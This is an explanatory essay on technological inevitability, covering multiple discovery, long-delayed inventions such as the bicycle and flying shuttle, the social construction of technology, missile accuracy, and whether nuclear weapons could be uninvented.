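A better way to measure multiples is to take all the work in a field and count how much of it was duplicated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts to do this. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually deposit each finished model in a shared database, where it stays confidential until publication. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore use deposits, rather than publications, to identify when two teams had completed closely related work. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Clancy gets a similar figure, about 2.5 per cent per project, from a 1966 survey of scientists. The figure for American patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02 per cent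 of the patents granted on applications from a comparable period.

Clancy uses such figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. If a rival has a 2 per cent chance of publishing the idea in any year that it remains unpublished (the hazard rate), the chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is 0.98^20, or 67 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it is 54 per cent. The idea in a typical scientific paper may therefore go unpublished for decades if its discoverer drops it.

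Important ideas are more likely to be invented more than once because more people pursue them. Proteins that two or more teams had worked out received an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is only 12 per cent. Clancy chose the 10 per cent as an illustration, so the 12 per cent is not an estimate, but the example shows how the lists can be full of famous cases when multiples are rare overall.

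The ideas most at risk are those whose importance nobody can see in advance. Few people work on them, so if one person gives up, a long time may pass before anyone else tries.

These counts still miss rivals who stopped early, as Merton would have objected. In the 1966 survey, 63 per cent of scientists said somebody had anticipated their work at least once. One way to answer this objection is to look at people who could not have learned that somebody had beaten them.

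### Discoverers out of contact

War and politics have separated scientists several times. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, who compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides. Before 1914, scientists on opposite sides had worked on similar topics. Their topics then grew further apart each year until the war ended.

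American and Soviet mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years on one problem and asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. Around 1990 he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. This case is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly every discovery is soon made independently by someone else. But nobody seems to have checked how many of the *most important* Soviet results the Americans had missed.

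Research on nuclear fission during the Second World War supports the case for inevitability. According to the historian Spencer Weart, whose work Kelly summarises, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently found the four-factor formula, even though secrecy kept them apart. Physicists use the formula to help work out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. All six teams had started from the same published discovery of fission and had strong reasons to pursue it.

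However, the teams wrote the formula in different ways and emphasised different factors, and only two made it part of their experimental work. Germany had the formula but never mounted a sustained effort to build a bomb. Rival states may therefore acquire the same knowledge at about the same time without all building the same weapon.

Before regular ocean travel, societies were separated for much longer. Kelly, who argues that the course of technology is largely predetermined, gives the example of the blowgun, which hunters invented in both the Americas and South-East Asia. In both places they padded the dart with fibre, poisoned its tip and held the tube with both hands near the mouth. Societies in several parts of the world also took up farming independently about six times. The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 parallels between the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including reed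 boats, bronze mirrors with handles and counting boards.

Kelly also tried to measure whether inventions came in the same order in different regions. He used a list by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations that had arisen separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the three regions scored 0.93. When Kelly added the Americas, the score fell to 0.85.

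This is evidence that people with similar needs and materials often arrive at similar tools, but it is weaker evidence that inventions are inevitable. Troeng's list contains only innovations that appeared in at least three regions, so it excludes everything that arose once or twice. Even so, only 22 of the 53 are known to have also appeared in the Americas. Part of the order in which innovations appeared is logically necessary, since people cannot make an axe before they can make a blade. The first settlers of the Americas may also have brought some of the older techniques with them.

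Lists of parallel inventions leave out cases like the wheel in the ancient Americas. People there put wheels on toys, but archaeologists have found no carts or potter's wheels. This shows that societies can do without a basic technology for thousands of years, though not that they chose to. Many societies in the Americas had no large animals to pull a cart.

### Replaying the tape

Even the separated continents were not a proper experiment, because historians cannot rerun history from the same starting point. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined doing this with evolution by rewinding "life's tape", erasing everything that had happened, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result each time, because a slight change in an early event would send evolution down another path.

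In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks what would happen if we replayed the history of technology. Much of the essay argues for strong path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Clancy regards the separated groups of scientists as small replays, and they diverged noticeably. Many technologies also combine earlier ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous: there are more than 75 million ways to choose five components from just 100. People explore a small share of these combinations, rather haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to attract more work.

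Clancy nevertheless thinks Gould's conclusion goes too far when applied to technology. Most combinations may be useless, which would leave far fewer for inventors to find. Nature also has regularities that people can discover by many routes. For example, one person studying magnets and another studying batteries may both learn about electromagnetism. Unlike biological evolution, inventors can look ahead and skip designs that seem hopeless.

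Clancy therefore suspects that the major paradigms would turn up eventually, even if history were replayed and much else changed. This fits the evidence that important ideas have more potential discoverers than minor ones. But it remains a judgement, because we can't infer what a whole civilisation would eventually invent from measurements of duplicated papers or proteins. It also assumes, as Bostrom's completion conjecture does, that people keep looking.

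### Replaceable inventors and collective restraint

Multiple discovery is good evidence that individual inventors are often replaceable, especially when an invention's value is obvious in advance. One chemist's refusal to work on aluminium in 1886 would have achieved almost nothing, though it might still have had moral value.

Simultaneous inventions do not show that a group cannot hold back from developing a technology, because in nearly all these cases several people were trying to make the invention and nobody was trying to prevent it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have focused their attention on the problem. Governments cannot easily take away the knowledge, but they can change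 what people work on through funding, law and rewards.

Restraining every inventor can reduce the chance of an invention far more than removing one. If thirty laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making an invention in the next ten years, the chance that none succeeds is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. Closing one laboratory raises it only to about 5 per cent, but an enforced agreement that reduces every laboratory's chance to 1 per cent raises it to 74 per cent.

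The agreement works because it affects all the laboratories at once. Héroult was a backup in case Hall failed, but he would have been a poor one if both had faced the same ban. The agreement's effect therefore depends heavily on how many laboratories obey it. If five of the thirty ignore it and keep their 10 per cent chance, the chance that nobody makes the invention in those ten years falls from 74 per cent to 46 per cent.

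## Why did some feasible inventions wait for centuries?

Some inventions came centuries after people seem to have had all the knowledge, materials and skill they needed.

| Invention | When people seem to have had what they needed | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Practical steam engine | First century AD | 1712 |
| Bicycle | Middle Ages or earlier | 1817 without pedals, 1885 in its modern form |
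| Carts in Mexico and Central America | First millennium AD | Sixteenth century, with the Spanish |
| Flying shuttle | Antiquity | 1733 |
| Hot-air balloon | Middle Ages or earlier | 1783 |

Perhaps a necessary part or material was missing after all. People may have had little to gain from the invention, especially where labour was cheap. Guilds and governments may have opposed it. Or perhaps few people were looking for improvements, or nobody thought of the idea.

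Gaps this long are unusual. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok describes how the writer Brian Potter used the AI system Claude to assess whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. In most cases they could not. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, so it was not feasible until the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The exceptions included the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, which came long after they became feasible.

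Chance alone would produce some long waits. Suppose the yearly chance of somebody making a feasible invention is constant, and the average wait is a hundred years. The share of inventions that take longer than *t* years is then e^(−*t*/100), so about 5 per cent take longer than three centuries. Anyone who collects examples of late inventions will include these, and may look for a special cause when the delay was due to chance.

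### Missing parts

Hero of Alexandria, an engineer of the first century AD, described a hollow sphere that spins as steam escapes from two bent tubes. The sphere was a very poor source of power, although the British Library, in *Ancient steam engines*, credits Greek engineers with inventing the steam engine more than 1,500 years before James Watt. Paul Keyser, in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*, points out that the joint on which the sphere turns must either rub or leak, and that the sphere spins too fast for simple gears. Hero knew about water wheels and could have aimed a jet of steam at one if he had wanted power. Keyser thinks Hero was trying to refute Aristotle, who argued that an animal can move only by pushing against something stationary outside itself.

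In the engine that Thomas Newcomen built in 1712, steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, argues that the Romans could not have built this without developing new technologies, because they had never needed strong, accurate cylinders. By Newcomen's time, Europeans had spent three centuries perfecting one kind, the cannon.

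Devereaux also thinks the Romans would have had no profitable use for the engine. It burned so much fuel that it paid only where fuel was extremely cheap, in practice at the top of a coal mine. England had deep coal mines because it had cleared most of its forests, so people burned coal at home and eventually used up the seams near the surface. *Romae Industriae*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Rome also had a large demand for heat and turning power. Some Roman potteries could fire 40,000 pots at once, and miners at Rio Tinto in Spain used a series of wheels to lift water. But these were metal mines, so somebody would have had to carry the fuel there.

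Rihll (2008), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, argues that many ancient slaves did highly skilled work and had a reason to become more productive, because they might earn their freedom. This counts against the older explanation that slave labour made machines pointless. And if the Romans could not have built the steam engine, we do not need slavery to explain why they didn't.

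It is less clear when the engine became feasible. According to the usual account, Newcomen's engine depended on discoveries about vacuums and air pressure that began in the 1640s. The economic historian Anton Howes doubts that these discoveries were necessary in *Why Wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?* In 1615 the French engineer Salomon de Caus described a fountain whose copper vessels pushed water out as the sun heated them and drew more in as they cooled at night. It used atmospheric pressure before anyone had shown that the atmosphere has weight. If someone could have developed this fountain into a working engine, the delay was closer to one century than to sixteen.

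The bicycle is harder to explain. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a German, built a two-wheeled wooden machine that the rider pushed along with his feet. Bicycles had pedals by the 1860s, and the modern chain-driven design appeared in 1885. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of progress, asks in *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* why nobody had built even Drais's version earlier.

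Crawford finds that the most obvious explanations for the bicycle's late arrival are weak. Poor roads do not explain it well, because people could ride on dirt and roads improved partly because cyclists campaigned for them. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, gives more weight to the shortage of hard roads. The availability of horses is also a weak explanation, because they cost more to keep than bicycles and inventors had been trying to replace them for centuries. Better metalworking and rubber tyres help explain why a practical bicycle came only in the 1880s, but they do not explain the wait for Drais's machine, which had a wooden frame and iron tyres. Earlier inventors had copied the four-wheeled carriage, which was too heavy, and Crawford could not say why they never copied a horse and rider instead.

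A reader then told Crawford that Drais had reportedly used brass ball bearings, which were much newer than wood and iron and may have been essential for reducing friction. In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay for the blog The Roots of Progress, Crawford concluded that anyone who claims an invention could have come earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process, because any one of them might have been the obstacle. Charts of past inventions are only partly helpful, because an inventor may use a part without needing it. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes one such chart, which has over 1,550 entries and traces how technologies descend from earlier ones.

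In Crawford's view, the best evidence that a part was essential is that well-motivated people tried and failed without it, then succeeded by a wide margin once they had it. Vacuum tubes meet this standard for electronic computers. ENIAC (1945), the first such computer, used them and multiplied over 2,000 times faster than a machine built with magnetic relays. There is no such evidence that the bicycle needed better bearings, because nobody is known to have tried a two-wheeled machine with worse ones. A carpenter could make one today with greased wooden bearings to see whether it was worth riding.

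### Wheels without carts

In Mexico and Central America, potters of the first millennium AD made clay dogs, jaguars and other animals that rolled on wheels. Scholars cited by Cabinet magazine think people used the figurines mainly in rituals. So at least some people had the idea of a wheel on an axle, yet nobody there seems to have built a cart.

The Bowers Museum in California gives the usual reasons for the lack of wheeled transport in Mesoamerica: the largest domesticated animals were small dogs and turkeys, and much of the land was mountain, forest or swamp. Neither reason explains the lack of handcarts on flat ground. Uncovered History's *Mesoamerican Wheeled Toys* points out that the city of Teotihuacan, whose builders moved huge amounts of stone for their pyramids, stands on a wide plain.

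But the lack of handcarts may need no local explanation. Europeans used carts for thousands of years without making a wheelbarrow, according to the economic historian Joel Mokyr in *Natural History and Economic History* (2000). The wheelbarrow appeared there only in the middle of the twelfth century, about a thousand years after it appeared in China, and then spread very quickly. A shortage of oxen cannot explain that delay. Mokyr distinguishes between what a society knows about nature and the techniques someone in it has thought of. On this account, Europeans had long known enough to make a wheelbarrow, but apparently no one had thought of it.

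Mesoamerican wheeled figurines do not prove that carts were feasible there. A clay dog weighs very little, while a cart that carries stone needs strong, round wheels and an axle that does not jam or split. We also cannot learn much from the use of carts after the Spanish conquest. The Spanish brought oxen, iron tools and experienced cartwrights all at once, so we cannot tell which of these had been missing.

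### The flying shuttle

Weavers make cloth by passing a shuttle carrying thread from side to side through the other threads on the loom. They did this by hand until 1733, when John Kay of Bury in Lancashire patented a loom with a box at each side to catch the shuttle and a cord to jerk it across. The economist John Kay, who is not closely related, writes that this one invention more than doubled productivity.

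In *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*, Howes describes Kay's flying shuttle as an addition of wood and string that needed no science or special skill. Looms had already improved a great deal by then, so the Victorian inventor he quotes was exaggerating when he wrote that weavers had gone five thousand years without making their work any faster. Devereaux estimates that the usual Roman loom was about a tenth as productive as one with a flying shuttle, and much of this difference came from earlier inventions. Kay's device suited the horizontal loom with treadles. Europeans adopted that loom only around the eleventh century, which reduces the wait in Europe to about seven hundred years, still a long time for such a simple device.

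Cheap labour does not explain well why the flying shuttle came so late. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that people invent labour-saving machines where wages are high compared with the cost of equipment and energy, as they were in eighteenth-century Britain. In a hypothetical example, a spinning machine costs 70 shillings and saves a hundred days of work a year. If a spinner earns one shilling a day, the machine pays for itself in about eight months, but if she earns a twelfth of that, it takes more than eight years. An expensive machine might therefore pay in England and not in India. The argument is weaker for a device of wood and string like the flying shuttle, because where weavers earn little, so do the carpenters who would make it. English wages were also high in the fifteenth century, after the Black Death had made workers scarce, but nobody invented the flying shuttle then.

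Demand may also have been low because most of the labour in making cloth went into spinning. According to the encyclopaedia article *Flying shuttle*, it took four spinners to supply one weaver. If weaving was a fifth of the work, doubling a weaver's speed saved only a tenth of the labour in a piece of cloth, and the weaver would soon run out of yarn. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a tenth of the labour in England's main industry was still worth a lot of money.

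Many people did oppose the device. Howes says that it was technically illegal because it saved labour and that angry weavers drove Kay out of the country. Another encyclopaedia article, *John Kay (flying shuttle)*, says the story that a mob attacked his house in 1753 was probably made up later, and puts him in France at the time. It adds that the shuttle was in general use in Britain only by 1760, and then only for cotton. So opposition may have slowed adoption by a generation, but it does not explain why nobody had made the device before, unless earlier inventors expected trouble and kept quiet. Some historians believe that someone in Languedoc, in southern France, built a flying shuttle a year before Kay and that state cloth inspectors destroyed it, though the records are poor.

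Howes's own explanation is that most people never think of improving things, and that those who do usually picked up the habit from someone else. He recalls a conference where the name tags kept flipping over and hiding the names. Only one of the several hundred people there thought of the easy fix, which was to write their name on the back as well.

This explanation fits the flying shuttle better than the others do, but it is hard to test. The argument is circular if the only evidence that few people were looking for improvements is that few improvements were made. Howes's research on the lives of British innovators provides the right kind of evidence. Historians could use it to check whether inventors had usually met another inventor before they invented anything themselves, and whether similar people who had not met one were less inventive.

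### Missing ideas

Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier, from a family of French paper makers, flew a hot-air balloon of cloth and paper in June 1783. People in China had long used the same principle to fly small paper lanterns, which rose on the heat of a flame. The brothers succeeded without understanding the principle, since they believed that burning straw and wool gave off a special light gas.

Demand appeared as soon as people saw a balloon. GBH's *How Benjamin Franklin Invented a Weight Loss Program Using Balloons* (2013) describes Parisians of the 1780s floating over the city with champagne and roast duck sandwiches. The physicist Jacques Charles launched a different kind of balloon, filled with hydrogen, less than three months after hearing about the Montgolfiers' flight. This suggests that the materials were already available and that people had lacked the idea or had not taken it seriously.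 However, a balloon large enough to lift a person needs a lot of fine cloth, and the cost may have deterred people before the eighteenth century.

The bow may be a more extreme case. It needs only a springy piece of wood, a cord and a light arrow, and hunters in most of the world eventually used it. Yet some archaeologists think it was invented independently very few times and that nearly everyone else learned of it from others. People lived in Australia for some 50,000 years and hunted with spears and spear-throwers, but apparently never invented the bow. In most of North America, people used spear-throwers for thousands of years before the bow reached them, probably from the north. If such a useful weapon was so hard to think of, an invention's feasibility does little to ensure that anyone will come up with it.

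The evidence for how often the bow was invented is thin. Wood and cord rot, so archaeologists often infer a bow from the size of a stone point, and they cannot always tell whether the people of a region invented it or copied it. Even if the bow had only one or two origins, it might not have been hard to invent, because once it had spread across Africa, Europe and Asia, nobody there had any reason to invent it again. Only isolated populations provide a fair test of how hard it was to invent, and there were few of them.

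### Are the waits getting shorter?

Crawford later proposed a general model of these waits in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*. In this model, the wait begins once an invention is technically possible and people would pay for it. Its length depends on how much research people do, how quickly they hear about one another's work, how large the reward is, and whether the work is taboo. Crawford considers a wait of many years normal for recent inventions, several decades for those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries for earlier ones. By this standard, even the bicycle no longer seemed surprisingly late.

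The time it takes to find an improvement depends heavily on how many people are looking for it. If *N* people are looking, and each has a chance *p* of finding it in any year, the average wait is roughly 1/(*N* × *p*) years. If *p* is one in 100,000, the average wait is a thousand years with a hundred people looking and ten years with ten thousand. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* raises the question of how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many AI systems that matched human abilities. By the formula above, ten times as many researchers would find the idea in a tenth of the time, but they might still have to wait for experiments and construction.

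The model is plausible, but Crawford has not fitted it to data, and it has so many factors that it could explain almost any wait. Recent waits also look shorter than they are, because the longest have not ended yet. A device that people could have made since 1950 but that nobody thinks of until 2150 cannot appear on a list of late inventions today.

Still, more people now look for inventions, with better funding and faster news of one another's results, so waits have probably become shorter where the reward is large and obvious. It is therefore risky to rely on nobody thinking of a dangerous technology. But a government can lengthen the wait. In the example, a ban that cut the number of people looking from ten thousand to a hundred would raise the average wait from ten years to a thousand, if each person's chance of success stayed the same. That chance would tend to rise if Bostrom is right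 about general progress.

### Waiting without deciding

The flying shuttle, and probably the hot-air balloon, were feasible long before anyone built them, so people do not always build a useful technology as soon as they can. These cases are weak evidence that people can forgo one, because nobody was deliberately holding back. Weavers needed no law or agreement to keep them from using the shuttle, and none were tempted to use it, so their long wait shows little about whether restraint would last among people who knew what they were giving up.

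The inspectors in Languedoc did make a choice, if the story is true, but England had the shuttle a year later. Hunters on Cape York, in the far north of Australia, came closer to forgoing a technology. They had contact with Torres Strait Islanders who used bows, but they mostly kept their spears and spear-throwers. These worked well for the animals they hunted, so they may have given up very little.

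## Does society decide what a technology becomes?

People who know how to build something can still disagree about what it is for and what it should look like. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied such disagreements in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Their paper helped found the social construction of technology, a research programme that explains why a design succeeded by studying how groups gave it meaning and settled disputes over it. They objected to histories that arrange old machines as steps towards the modern one, because this makes the winning design look inevitable.

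If they are right, claims that a technology had to take a certain form are often false. The evidence about form does not show that people could have done without the technology altogether, although related research on nuclear weapons comes closer to supporting that conclusion.

### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker begin by identifying the relevant social groups. A group is relevant if the artefact means something to its members, and it counts as a single group only if they all see the artefact the same way. For the bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, the groups included makers, riders and people who hated bicycles. One touring clergyman complained that people in some districts threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels. Women were a separate group from other cyclists because custom allowed them to ride only tricycles, not the high-wheeled bicycle. In 1885 a magazine's advice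 column told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful", and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church.

Interpretive flexibility means that different groups can see the same artefact as a different thing with different problems. The high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, had pedals fixed directly to its front wheel, so each turn of the pedals moved it forward by the wheel's circumference. At one turn per second, a rider travelled at about 12 kilometres an hour on a 42-inch wheel and about 16 on a 56-inch wheel. Athletic young men rode for sport and wanted speed, so makers gave them larger and larger wheels.

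Women and older men saw the same bicycle as unsafe. The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel and usually flew over the handlebars if the wheel unexpectedly hit a large stone. Engineers working on this problem lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or, like Harry Lawson in his Bicyclette of 1879, used a chain to drive the rear wheel. Engineers who worked for racing men were taking the high-wheeler in the opposite direction.

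Pinch and Bijker call the end of a dispute between groups "closure". It requires only that the groups come to see the problem as solved, even if it isn't. Advertisers sometimes try to achieve this with words alone. The makers of the Facile, a somewhat lower version of the high-wheeled bicycle, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that the rider still sat dangerously high and far forward.

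Closure can also happen when people find a different problem for a design to solve, as with the air tyre. John Boyd Dunlop and its other promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, which was worse on bicycles with small wheels. Sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think vibration was a problem. The public laughed at the "sausage tyre", and most engineers disliked it. One reviewer feared that it would slip on muddy roads and thought its ugliness alone would keep it out of general use. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. The crowd laughed at first, but the bicycle outpaced all its rivals. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy, riding on air tyres, won every British championship for low-wheeled "safety" bicycles, and soon no serious racer used anything else. Racing cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, though they had never agreed that they needed a cure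 for vibration.

The last concept, stabilisation, is a matter of degree. Pinch and Bijker measure it partly by how much people have to explain when they mention the artefact. Nobody in 1879 would have understood the term "safety bicycle", but by 1898 everyone knew that it meant low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. On this view, the invention of the safety bicycle took nineteen years. Lawson's Bicyclette, which now looks like an important step towards it, sold badly, while some modified high-wheelers that now look like oddities were commercial products.

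Engineering also limited what the groups could settle on. A chain can turn a 28-inch wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, which carries the rider as far as a 56-inch wheel turned once. Once chain drives worked well, a low seat no longer meant a slow bicycle, so one design could satisfy both racers and cautious riders. The air tyre won races because it was faster. Pinch and Bijker point out that people could have judged tyres by comfort or by performance on ordinary roads instead of by racing. That is true, but once people had chosen racing as the test, the result depended on which tyre was faster.

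### Two challenges to the approach

In 2002, the cycling historian Nick Clayton argued in *Technology and Culture* that Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle relied on poor secondary histories and got facts wrong. They defended their approach in the same journal. How much such errors matter depends on which claim they affect. If it turned out that Dunlop had promoted his tyre for its speed from the beginning, for example, nobody would have needed to redefine the problem, and Pinch and Bijker would lose their best-known case of closure by redefinition. Their broader claim that different groups wanted different things from bicycles is safer, because they support it with period magazines, advertisements and exhibition reviews.

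Langdon Winner, who had described technological drift in the 1970s, made a more fundamental criticism in 1993. Winner agreed that society shapes technology, according to STS Infrastructures' *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, a reader's notes on the article. But he thought the new approach left out too much:

- **Excluded groups.** A historian who studies the groups that took part in a dispute will miss people whom others kept out of it, and proposals that nobody with influence ever raised. Notes by STS Infrastructures treat this neglect of "irrelevant social groups" as the approach's major defect in Winner's eyes.
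- **Structure.** The bicycle story reads as though many groups bargained on roughly equal terms. In *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman develop the same complaint, and propose concepts from organisational sociology and political economy for studying how structure influences design.
- **Consequences.** Historians who explain why a design won may say little about what it went on to do to people's lives.

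The first charge is partly unfair to the 1984 paper, which includes women and people who attacked cyclists. Pinch and Bijker also said that relating a technology's design to wider politics was a later stage of their programme that still had to be done. In 1995, Bijker answered the charge about structure mainly with the idea of a "technological frame", according to *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*. A frame is roughly the shared goals, theories and habits that guide how a group thinks about an artefact. Frames help explain why a group never considers some options, but they are less useful for explaining why some groups have resources such as a factory or an army and others don't.

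A historian who studies a technology's origins can reasonably leave its consequences to others. But people deciding whether to have the technology at all need to know what it will do, and they can't learn that from a study of how its design prevailed over others.

### Did missiles have to become more accurate?

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, applied similar ideas to weapons. Long-range missiles became far more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) argues that this was not a natural trajectory, meaning a path along which the technology would have improved whatever anyone wanted.

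How accurate a missile needs to be depends on its target. A missile can destroy a city even if it lands a long way from the centre, but it has to land very close to a concrete silo to destroy the missile inside. By a standard rule of thumb, a warhead's power to destroy a target like a silo is proportional to *Y*^(2/3) / *C*², where *Y* is its explosive yield and *C* is its typical miss distance, so halving the miss distance achieves as much as multiplying the yield by eight. A government has a strong reason to pay for this accuracy if it wants to destroy the other side's missiles, but little reason if it plans only to retaliate against cities.

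Guidance systems kept getting more accurate where an organisation with a large budget kept asking for accuracy, and American organisations differed in how much they wanted it. The US Navy built its first submarine missile, Polaris, to retaliate against cities, and did not make great accuracy a priority. People in the Air Force who wanted to be able to hit missile silos pressed much harder for it. Airlines used closely related instruments, but once these were accurate enough to guide an airliner across an ocean, the airlines cared more about reliability and cost.

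Expectations also help shape what a technology becomes. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) gives the example of Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Engineers and investors who believed it planned for the next doubling, which helped make it happen. MacKenzie adds that belief is not enough, because physical or social conditions prevent many confident forecasts from coming true.

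This is good evidence that institutions set the pace of improvement, but weaker evidence that missiles could have stayed inaccurate for good. The Navy had once cared less about accuracy, but in 1990 it deployed Trident II, which was accurate enough to threaten silos. Acquiring that accuracy took the Navy about thirty years. The organisations involved disagreed only about how well missiles should perform, and none proposed doing without them.

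### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that the world could lose some of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons, so the common claim that nobody can uninvent them is only half true. Explicit knowledge can be written down, stored and copied. Tacit knowledge, in their definition as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it through practice, usually alongside somebody who already has it. If weapons design depends on such skill, and everybody stopped designing and making the weapons for perhaps two generations, the people with the skill would die, and their successors would have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

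The history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, supports this. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb, and some expected the rest to be simple once they had the plutonium. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The staff had to learn to cast plutonium, mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and detonate it at many points almost simultaneously. In 1944 they had to abandon their plan for a plutonium gun, which would have fired one piece of the metal into another, because plutonium from reactors turned out to emit too many neutrons.

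MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Even in the late 1980s, with some of the world's fastest computers, designers could not work out from basic physics exactly how a weapon would behave. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and by one estimate the United States had only about fifty good designers. One of them tried to put all of the designers' knowledge into a secret textbook but could not.

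MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these witnesses had an interest in the matter. Some of the testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and designers who say their judgement is irreplaceable are also defending their jobs. The witnesses had also worked mostly on compact, highly refined weapons, which leave less room for error than a simple bomb.

The attempts to copy an existing bomb avoid this problem. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, with a diagram. The Soviet team decided to copy it but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. According to the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

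Britain had an additional advantage, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and compiled a manual from memory. Building a bomb still took them five years, from 1947 to 1952. They could not stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. They also ended up changing the design, partly because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon.

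The time these programmes took is only rough evidence about tacit skill. The Soviet Union had to create an entire atomic industry in those four years, and Britain had fewer resources than the United States for producing plutonium, so either might have needed almost as long even with perfect instructions. The skill was evidently hard to acquire, but the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all acquired it, and their first tests all seem to have succeeded. This also counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi, because as far as anyone knows, nobody who had designed a successful weapon trained the French or the Chinese. The Chinese did recover useful data on implosion from papers that two Soviet designers shredded and left behind in 1960, but they could not have learned tacit skill from those papers.

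The most serious objection is that building the bomb again would be easier than building it the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede three points that support this. Later designers would know roughly how hard the task was, which the Los Alamos scientists had badly underestimated. They could draw on skills from civil nuclear power and conventional weapons. And there might be a simpler way to make a crude bomb that works. Beyond these three points, plutonium lasts long after its designers' knowledge is gone, since the main isotope in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A state that had kept some would avoid much of the work that occupied the Soviet Union until 1949.

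A rich state that set out to rebuild the bomb would therefore probably need a few years at most, as the United States did in the 1940s. "Uninvented" is too strong if it suggests that the weapons would be as far out of reach as they were in 1900. Other states would gain some warning, though it would be less useful if the work is easy to hide.

A partial halt would erase much less knowledge. When the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, its laboratories kept studying weapons through computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments, and they continued to maintain the existing bombs. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that skill might still be lost by accident as experienced designers retired. That could make refined new designs riskier, but staff who maintain thousands of weapons will not forget how to make a simple one. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats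 the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a nuclear weapons complex. States would also have to dismantle its materials and institutions, change what the weapons mean to people, and find new ways to govern what remained.

### From an open form to an unbuilt capability

Even if historians showed that every design of some technology could have failed, it would not follow that all the designs could have failed together. In a raffle where somebody must win, any one ticket could lose, but they cannot all lose. The high-wheeler, the Bicyclette and the safety bicycle competed over how people would ride, and people would have been riding bicycles whichever design had won.

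The argument also needs the premise that all the designs depended on something a particular group could have withheld, and kept withholding, such as a scarce material, public money, permission to test or customers' willingness to buy.

It is not plausible that society could have forgone the bicycle. Its makers used ordinary materials, worked in many separate firms and had eager customers. Opponents who wanted no bicycles at all had only stones and sticks, and never came close to stopping their spread. Winner's complaint about power applies here, since a historian can find disputes over every part of a machine even though nobody with the power to stop it ever wanted to.

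The claim that a feasible technology can be forgone is more plausible for missile accuracy. Better guidance needed expensive laboratories and repeated test flights, which each superpower's government paid for. Either government could have stopped its own progress by refusing to pay. To keep all missiles inaccurate, both would have had to refuse, and each would have needed some way to check that the other was keeping its word. Test flights are hard to hide, which would have made checking easier.

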